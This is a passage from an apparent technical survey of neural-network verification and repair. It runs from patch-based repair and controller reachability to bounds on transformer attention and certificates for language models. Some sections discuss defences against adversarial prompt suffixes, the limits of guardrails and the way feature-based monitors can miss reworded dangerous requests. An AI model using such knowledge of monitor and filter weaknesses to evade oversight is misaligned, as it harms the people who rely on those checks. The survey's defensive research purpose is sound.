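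The SqueezeNet figure is for the best layer, which was chosen with the same photographs used to measure the loss. For the full set of 752, two of the ten layers provably had no repair, and the repair attempt on another timed out.

The ACAS Xu repair did not prove φ8, because the property covers a five-dimensional region and Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the linear pieces of such a network only on lines and two-dimensional slices. φ8 also allows either of two advisories, and a linear program cannot express "or", so at each corner they required the one the original network had scored higher. This requirement is stricter than φ8.

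### Patching only the faulty region

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, leave the original weights alone and add a small patch network that is active only near the fault. Their method, REASSURE, repairs one linear piece at a time:

1. Find the linear piece that contains the faulty input.
2. Use linear programming to find the smallest linear correction that makes the property hold on the whole piece.
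3. Build a support function g from ReLUs that is 1 on the piece and falls quickly to 0 outside it.
4. Use g to switch the correction on and off, and add the result to the network's output.

In the small network, three of the four triangles contain faults, and a constant correction of just over 0.2 repairs them all. The new margin is roughly

m = 1 − h1 − h2 + 0.2·g.

If g falls to 0 within 0.01 of the box, (−50, 51.1) keeps its old class. But the patch then changes the margin by 20 per unit of x1 at the edge of the box, compared with at most 2 in the original network, so inputs near the edge may tolerate less noise than before.

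Fu and Li prove that a repair always exists and that it leaves pieces not touching the patched one unchanged. If g falls steeply enough, neighbouring pieces that already satisfied the property still satisfy it.

REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty pieces of a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units. The repair took 2.5 seconds and lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%. The method of Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired all 87, but took 26 seconds and left accuracy at 85.6%. However, each REASSURE patch added 66 parameters on average, so the 87 patches added about 5,700 parameters to a network that started with about 3,000.

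Fu and Li attached the patches to a late hidden layer of a version of the image classifier AlexNet with about 60 million parameters. They repaired the network's output on 50 photographs, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. A patch in a hidden layer keeps the guarantee for the repaired photographs, but it can also change the output on inputs that look quite different from them.

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents PatchPro, a tool that repairs a whole noise box instead of a single linear piece. PatchPro checks whether an input lies in a repaired box and, if so, adds the output of that box's patch. It trains each patch on a verifier's bound, as in certified training, until the bound proves the property. If training gets stuck, the tool cuts the box into smaller pieces.

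For large image classifiers, PatchPro also works from a late hidden layer. It uses attacked images to estimate the range of values at that layer. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that these repairs have no proof, because the estimated range may miss some values.

### Whether repairs generalise

A repair that changes a network's output only on the targeted inputs does not correct its errors on other inputs. Fu and Li repaired 100 misclassified images from the MNIST test set, and test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. The repaired images are 1% of the test set, so they account for the whole gain.

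Chi and colleagues compared several methods on the larger of their two fully connected MNIST networks. They gave each method 200 adversarial examples with noise of 0.1, then tested it on other adversarial examples from the same boxes. APRNN is a 2023 method that repairs a network without changing its architecture.

| Method | Listed failures fixed | Other failures in the same boxes fixed | Accuracy lost (points) | Time (seconds) |
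|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 100% | 49.6% | 6.1 | 446 |
| APRNN | 100% | 46.8% | 27.7 | 96 |
| REASSURE | 100% | 2.5% | 0.0 | 6,801 |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 75 |

REASSURE fixed few of the other failures because a noise box contains many linear pieces and each patch covers only one. Changing the weights fixed about half of those failures but caused errors elsewhere.

PatchPro's results for entirely new images are much less convincing. On CIFAR-10, Chi and colleagues report that one repaired network kept 93.4% accuracy under attack with noise of 8/255, far above the best model in Bunzel's comparison. But PatchPro chooses the patches for a new image according to the class that the original network gives the image before the attack, which probably explains why the accuracy under attack exactly equals the network's ordinary accuracy. A deployed system would see only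 the attacked image. Chi and colleagues suggest detecting adversarial examples first, but the detection method they cite works only with high probability.

Repairs generalise better when the failures have a common cause. After Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired 100 lines between clear and foggy digits, accuracy on 10,000 foggy digits rose from 19.5% to 65.5%. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings raised it to 79.5%, with a smaller loss on clear digits, but gave no guarantee about the lines. With other settings, fine-tuning reduced accuracy by up to 56 points. In the ACAS Xu test, the repair also fixed 94.7% of 5,466 counterexamples outside the ten slices, but the network still violated φ8 on the other 290.

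*DeepProv* (2025) aims for wider effects than earlier methods. It adjusts selected units but gives no formal guarantees. On MNIST, it raised accuracy under Goodfellow's one-step attack from 5.3% to 73.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than one percentage point. Repairs made for one attack often helped against others, but they helped less against more complex attacks.

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use interval bounds to repair networks that treat people differently because of a sensitive attribute. They report that, in the best cases, their repairs generalise to 95.93% of a full dataset and 93.16% of the entire input space. These are among the strongest recent results for repairs that extend beyond the listed inputs.

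### When several repairs interfere

Repairing faults one after another can undo earlier repairs. Repairing them all at once avoids this, but the combined edit may damage other behaviour. On one CIFAR-10 network with noise of 8/255, Chi and colleagues found that APRNN lowered accuracy by 24 points when it repaired 50 images and by 82 points when it repaired 1,000, which left the network close to random guessing.

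Local patches can interfere where they meet, because both corrections would apply on the shared border. REASSURE avoids this by applying the first correction to both pieces, then adding only the difference between the two corrections on the second piece. Fu and Li prove that a new patch does not break an earlier one. In their collision-avoidance test, REASSURE broke none of the 79 correct pieces they checked, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's method broke as many as 8%.

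In a later comparison, Chi and colleagues repaired violations of φ2 in 35 ACAS Xu networks and measured how often the repaired network gave a different advisory from the original on 5,000 test inputs. The average was 85.1% for REASSURE, 88.8% for the method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, and zero for PatchPro. REASSURE's figure contradicts its locality theorem unless nearly all the test inputs were close to a patch, so the cause may be how the tool was set up, for example with patches that fade too slowly.

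Correcting a controller's last action before a failure is sometimes not enough. If a car is already going too fast to stop before an obstacle, the repair has to change an earlier action. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which uses a failed safety proof to find that action. It computes every state the system might reach. If any is unsafe, it looks for a safe alternative action at that step, and goes back another step if there is none.

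The controllers divide the possible states into finitely many cells and take one action in each, so ReachECO can change a single cell and leave the rest unchanged. Two repairs may still need different actions in the same cell, so the tool looks for a set of changes that satisfies all of them. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops and that any controller it reports as repaired is safe up to the stated time horizon, provided the model of the system's motion is correct. The tool may also return "unknown". It repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated control tasks.

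*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) also works locally, repairing a box-shaped region when a new obstacle appears.

### Correcting the output at run time

A correction layer leaves the network's errors in place and adjusts each output that breaks a rule. For a single linear rule a·y ≤ b, the nearest acceptable output to y is

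y' = y − a·ReLU(a·y − b)/(a·a).

Suppose the two class scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and the rule requires the first to be at least as high as the second. The layer changes both to 0.5. If the scores already satisfy the rule, the ReLU outputs zero and the layer leaves them unchanged. To make the first class score strictly higher, the rule must also include a small margin.

This gives a guarantee for every input the rule covers, without a verifier and for a network of any size, apart from rounding errors. With several rules, however, correcting one violation could cause another. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) describes how a layer called HardNet avoids this by moving the output parallel to the boundaries of rules that it already satisfies. Newer layers handle more kinds of rule:

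- *Pinet* (2025) keeps outputs inside convex sets, which have no dents or holes.
- *CAffNet* (2026) enforces any number of linear rules, which may depend on the input, using a direct formula.
- *HardNet++* (2026) handles curved boundaries through repeated corrections, which make violations as small as the user likes but not necessarily zero.

The corrected output is acceptable but not necessarily good. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) points out that researchers know less about how close an output is to the best solution when the layer has changed it a lot.

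Many properties also do not fit this form. The ACAS Xu property φ3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, so at least one of the other four scores must be lower. The acceptable outputs therefore do not form a convex set, and someone has to decide which turn the layer should favour. Local robustness fits even less well, because the layer would need the correct class of each new image.

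If a trusted older system exists, it can supply the correct answer. The original ACAS Xu lookup table is too large to store in full, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid that keeps only part of it. Developers divide the inputs into boxes, try to confirm that the network has the required property in each one, and store the table's entries for the boxes where they cannot. In flight, the system checks the stored boxes first and runs the network only if the input is in none of them. In an earlier version for horizontal manoeuvres, the network took up more memory than the stored entries.

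## Controllers, transformers and language models

Most of the properties described so far concern a single run of a network. A network that controls a machine runs many times a second, and each output changes the next input. Language models also run in a loop, adding one piece of text at a time to what they have already written. Two further problems with language models are that their inputs are words rather than measurements and that they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

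### Networks in a control loop

Suppose a machine's position x changes by u at each step, and a network chooses u to bring the machine back to 0:

u = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x)

This equals −0.5·x, so the position halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step and within 0.001 of the target after ten.

A verifier that bounds the network and the machine separately can't prove this. Interval bounds put u between −0.5 and 0.5, so the new position could be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the range has grown to about ±58. The calculation ignores that u is negative whenever x is positive. Linear bounds computed through the network and the machine's equation together preserve this relationship, and with the right slopes they give the exact range for the first step.

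Reachability analysis repeats this calculation to find a set containing every state the machine could be in at each step, then checks that none of these sets contains an unsafe state. Errors can build up even when each step's bound is as tight as its shape allows. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example whose state is a pair of numbers. Each step rotates the pair by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15% and adds a disturbance of up to ε/2 to both numbers. The true state never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero. But a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it, so the interval bounds grow by at least 20% per step, reaching ±13ε after 10 steps and more than ±22,000ε after 50.

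Discs avoid the problem because a rotated disc is still a disc of the same size. In this example, their radius never exceeds 4.7ε. Zonotopes, which Wendl and colleagues used to train controllers, also rotate without loss.

### Proofs for unlimited time

Reachability analysis normally covers a fixed number of steps. To prove that a machine eventually settles at its target, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like energy that is always running down:

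V(next x) < V(x) for every x in the region except the target.

V(x) = x² works for the machine above because its value after one step is 0.25·x². The verifier only has to check one step from each state in the region, and the proof then covers any number of steps.

A barrier function B does the same for safety. It is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe state, and no step leads from a state where B is at most 0 to one where it is positive. Suppose a disturbance can push the machine by up to 0.1 at each step, and positions more than 2 from the target are unsafe. If the machine starts within 1 of the target, B(x) = |x| − 1 works, because a step from any position within 1 of the target ends at most 0.6 from it.

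V or B is harder to find for a more complicated machine. Engineers often train a second network to serve as the function, using counterexample loops like those described earlier. The verifier then has to bound both networks along with the machine's equations. Near the target, V(x) and V(next x) are both close to 0, so even a slightly loose bound makes the proof fail. A common solution is to leave out a small region around the target and prove only that the machine reaches that region and stays there.

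All of these proofs assume that the equations describe the machine accurately. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) note that precise models of real robots are hard to obtain and may leave out some of the dynamics. Their reachability analysis of robots controlled by a language model does not rely on a precise model of the robot.

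### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Vision transformers do the same with patches of an image. In an attention layer, each token gathers information from other tokens. The network computes a query q for the token, and a key k and a value v for every token it can draw on, then combines them:

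score_j = q·k_j / √d

weight_j = exp(score_j) / (exp(score_1) + … + exp(score_n))

output = weight_1·v_1 + … + weight_n·v_n

Here d is the length of the query. The second formula is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but in attention the query and the keys both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound products of two variables. If q and k are single numbers between −1 and 1, then at q = k = 0 their product is 0, but even the tightest convex relaxation allows any value from −1 to 1. Splitting an undecided ReLU into two cases makes each case exact, whereas a product remains inexact however finely the ranges are split. Halving both ranges creates four cases and cuts the largest error from 1 to 0.25. Attention also multiplies the attention weights by the values, and since both vary with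 the input, the verifier has to bound these products too.

The softmax is hard because every weight depends on every score, through exponentials and a division. A verifier that bounds each weight separately also forgets that they add up to 1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three weights:

0.5 ≤ s1 ≤ 0.7

0.3 ≤ s2 ≤ 0.5

0.2 ≤ s3 ≤ 0.4

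Taken separately, these limits allow s1 and s2 both to be 0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the first token gets the most attention. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Their method therefore keeps the sum as a constraint and describes sets with polynomials, which can represent the products of queries and keys exactly. Winninger (2025) explored another extension of zonotopes, which adds constraints and on/off terms. Computing exact bounds from these extended zonotopes takes exponential time, and Winninger's faster approximation may be too loose for language models.

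Limiting how fast the whole network's output can change with its input, as Lipschitz networks do, suits transformers poorly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives three reasons. The limits concern distances between embeddings rather than differences between texts, they become more pessimistic with every layer, and they force attention to spread its weight evenly. But a head that has to pick out one token among hundreds must respond sharply to small differences in score.

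### From small vision transformers to GPT-2

According to Ladner and colleagues, the vision transformers in the yearly competition have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. In 2026, alpha,beta-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties for these networks. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, more than 1,600 times as many.

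Zhang, Huang and their co-authors report the first end-to-end verification of a language model the size of GPT-2 small. The property is that the model's most likely next token stays the same when each number in the input embeddings changes by up to ε. In their tests, ε was typically 0.001 or 0.002, which is 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. The original sentence is the only real text whose embeddings fall within this range, so the proof does not cover even a one-word change.

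The proof also has a gap, because the end-to-end results rely on an error estimated from samples. The method approximates several layers with a linear function and adds a term for the error. A proved limit on this error exists, but on a small test transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. For GPT-2, the paper doubles the estimate for safety. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests. The paper describes all its results as sound, but by the usual definition they are not, because the true error could exceed the estimate even when doubled.

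Larger models make the bounds looser. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while sampling and attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Each case took about 45 minutes.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) cover changes of wording by using, for each token, the smallest convex set that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms. When existing verifiers propagate these sets through all of GPT-2, the bounds become too loose to be useful, so Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time. They build each layer's input set from sampled values, so the separate proofs do not yet combine into a proof for the whole model.

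To join proofs about individual blocks, a verifier would have to show that every possible output of one block lies inside the set assumed for the next. At the GPT-2 layer studied most closely, the assumed sets were about five times too small. Better bounds may not be enough either, because the property being verified is often false. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases.

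### Models without attention

Some language models replace attention with a running state, which they update after each token:

new h = a·h + u,

where a is between 0 and 1 and both a and u can depend on the current token. If a is always 0.9 and an attacker can change u by up to 0.01, the state can never move by more than 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the text is. Xie and Alanwar prove that interval bounds lose nothing from one step to the next in such a model, since each number in the state is only ever multiplied by a positive factor. The bounds are still loose, but the looseness comes from calculating a and u.

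Certificates can cover texts of unlimited length, such as a document that follows any number of copies of a passage, each altered differently. Xie and Alanwar trained small minGRU models for this kind of certificate on one task. The models had almost as many certificates for these long texts as for the document alone, and they were over 80% accurate on unaltered text. Mamba, a better-known design, was less than 78% accurate in two of three training runs.

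A model that forgets quickly is also easier to bound. With a = 0.9, a word's influence shrinks to about 0.003% of its original size after 100 more tokens. The minGRU models had no detectable trace of a document after 4,096 tokens, so we can infer little from their certificates about models that have to remember a document.

### Turning sentences into points

*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) calculates that there are about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens, which is too many to check individually. It instead proves fairness properties by enclosing the embeddings of synonyms in zonotopes.

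Another approach uses a separate encoder to turn each sentence into a single point, called an embedding, which a small classifier then assigns to a category. Suppose a chatbot has to recognise when someone asks whether it is a machine. A developer collects many ways of asking the question, draws a box around their embeddings and proves that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. The classifier can be small enough for an ordinary verifier to handle.

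The weakness is that the box may leave out other ways of asking the question and may include sentences that mean something else. Marco Casadio and co-authors, who propose a general method for verifying language classifiers, call this mismatch the embedding gap. Enlarging the box covers more new paraphrases but also lets in more sentences with other meanings. Researchers can measure both problems on sample sentences, but that brings back the uncertainty of testing. The proof also takes as given the output of the encoder, which is usually far larger than the classifier.

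Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that it is hard to state a property of a language network that extends beyond the neighbourhood of one example, because the individual numbers in its input have no clear meaning. Bound propagation also needs the network's weights, but outsiders can only send inputs to a closed commercial model and look at the outputs.

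### Certificates from sampled text

Sampling works on a closed model as it does on any other network. If 2,995 randomly drawn prompts produce no harmful answers, the failure rate for prompts of that kind is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A service that answers a billion such prompts a day could still give up to a million harmful answers. Developers also learn little about deliberate misuse from this test, because attackers do not write typical prompts.

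A judge must also assess each answer, and when there are thousands of answers, the judge is often another model. If it misses one harmful answer in five, the developer can conclude from 2,995 passes only that the true rate is below 0.125%. To calculate that bound, the developer has to know how often the judge is wrong.

Randomised smoothing can cover an attacker's choice of words. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts it to mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each token through only some parts of the network. A simple version for text classifies many random extracts and returns the most common answer. Suppose a text has 100 words and each extract keeps 10 of them. If an attacker replaces r words, the probability that an extract contains none of them is

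(90/100)·(89/99)·(88/98)·…, with r factors.

An attacker who changes five words can affect at most about 42% of the extracts. If the right answer originally won 95% of them, it still wins at least 53%. With six changed words, the guarantee fails. The method also requires a classifier that works well on ten scattered words and a short list of possible answers to vote on. It doesn't work directly for free text, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice.

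A different certificate, from Kumar and colleagues in 2024, applies to a filter for harmful prompts. Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The defence runs the filter on 21 versions of the result, with 0 to 20 tokens removed from the end. One of these is the original prompt, so if the filter recognises that as harmful, the attack fails. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions grows rapidly, reaching 166,751 for up to three insertions in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long. Checking more versions also makes the defence more likely to block a harmless prompt by mistake.

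### Compact proofs

Interpretability researchers try to work out which algorithm a network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses such explanations to shorten proofs. In the small network from the first section, for example, the exact bound, 1 − 2e, follows immediately from the fact that h1 + h2 is the largest of four numbers. A verifier that doesn't use this fact has to split the problem into cases.

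Gross and colleagues studied small transformers trained to pick out the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all. A compact proof uses the fact that attention puts most of its weight on the largest number to establish a lower bound on accuracy with much less computation. The team compared 102 ways of constructing proofs on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

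The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation left out. Each component deviates slightly from the explained algorithm, without any pattern. The proof has to assume the worst case for each deviation, and these worst cases add up.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, rebuilds the network to make it easier to verify. Starting from a model the size of GPT-2 small, Somani replaced the softmax with a piecewise-linear function, removed the normalisation layers and swapped some attention heads for short, readable programs. The verified part chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. It matches a reference program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and the check takes 67 seconds.

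Running this part on every prompt would show the same thing. The proof adds robustness to changes in the numbers just before the output. If the correct mark leads by a margin m, and w1 to wd are the differences between the two marks' output weights, the choice survives every change of up to ε per number exactly when

m > ε·(|w1| + … + |wd|).

This held for every prompt with ε = 0.01.

Somani stresses that the result applies only to the rebuilt network and the listed prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list. For a similar task with brackets, no small part of the network gave exact answers, and the version that worked needed all 144 attention heads. In earlier experiments on a much smaller network, ordinary retraining restored the right behaviour by bypassing the inserted program, so a proof about the program would not have explained that behaviour.

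Formal analysis can also test explanations that researchers already use. Earlier work had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 small that detect repeated names. Zhang, Huang and their co-authors checked both heads on 60 sentences, with embedding noise of 0.0005. They proved that one head kept its main target in every sentence, but could prove this for the other head in only 1.7% of them.

Ladner and Althoff examined sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's values as a short list of features with readable labels. Their bounds on the difference between the autoencoder's output and the real values were wide, especially in later layers. Training an autoencoder to reduce a verifier's bound cut that bound by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature stays among the strongest when the wording changes. Someone monitoring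 a model through these features could therefore miss a dangerous request after a slight change of wording.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to go much further and obtain proofs that advanced AI systems are safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
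- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

Control engineers already use this scheme on a small scale. For the machine that returns to 0, the world model is the equation for its position, and the specification is that it never moves more than 2 units from the target. The proposal would extend the scheme to systems whose actions affect people, markets or living things.

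Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, doubts that anyone can model the world and harm well enough. A proof applies to the symbols in the model, and the most serious dangers involve things that nobody can describe precisely. Proving that a newly designed molecule is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body.

A world model can allow for a range of possible behaviour, as the barrier proof did with its disturbance of up to 0.1. But the range has to include whatever really happens, and only observation can support that assumption. Engineers have long experience and good measurements for an aircraft or a pendulum, but nobody has a comparable model for an AI system that gives advice to millions of people. A range wide enough to be safe for such a system might rule out nearly every useful action. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for open-ended systems but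 much weaker for narrow ones.

The specification is hard to write for the same reason that a pedestrian in a photograph is hard to define, and the difficulty is greater here. No formula covers every kind of harm, but partial properties could still help. For example, a system could be required to prove that a piece of control software stays within set limits before anyone runs it.

Other critics argue that verification is impossible in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses several theorems from logic to argue against verifying a fixed system, including Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given kind of behaviour. But this does not rule out a proof about one particular program, or about programs written to be easy to verify. Verification of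 ReLU networks is decidable, although it can take far too long. The paper also argues that no algorithm can determine whether a system that rewrites itself will stay safe. A developer could instead require a new proof before each change and reject any change that lacks one, although this would also reject some safe changes.

### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt designed to defeat it. Guardrails are filters and rules meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests. Vassilev adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

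Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with a policy that makes infinitely many prompts unacceptable, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. The key statement about an unacceptable prompt x is:

every program that outputs x is longer than n.

There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, so this is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts. The proof then goes as follows:

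1. Suppose the checker can verify the statement for some prompt, however large n is.
2. A program could search through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a case, then output that prompt.
3. The program has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes only about log2(n) bits to write. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits.
4. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n, yet it outputs a prompt that no program of that length can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the statement.

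This is a known result about the limits of proof, due to Gregory Chaitin. But the unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without determining that length. For example, no harmful prompt can get past a filter that accepts only prompts from a fixed list of harmless ones, or a useless filter that rejects every prompt. The theorem therefore does not show that every set of guardrails lets some harmful prompt through.

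Step 2 also searches through the unacceptable prompts, so the proof as written assumes a program that can recognise them, and such a program would itself be a perfect filter.

Vassilev extends the argument to real systems, which limit prompt length. A complete list of harmful prompts would then be finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle. Nobody could build the filter by compiling that list, because there are far too many possible prompts to examine.

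NIST recommends that developers keep searching for prompts that defeat their guardrails, update the guardrails when they find one, and limit the damage from attacks that succeed. This advice does not depend on the theorem, since there is direct evidence that attackers keep finding new prompts. For example, Vassilev reports that attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time in a large public competition.

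### Proofs about code

Formal guarantees have advanced much faster for ordinary software that AI systems help to verify than for neural networks themselves. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. A small, trusted proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model tries again. The check doesn't depend on how the model works or whether it is reliable.

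*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude models wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One of these properties is that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

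Programming languages define exactly what a memory error is, so these proofs avoid most of the specification problem. Someone still has to check that each formal statement means what its users think it means, since a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong property. The proofs cover the libraries, not the model that wrote them. Claude's behaviour in a conversation has no such definition of an error, and nobody has proved a comparable property of it.
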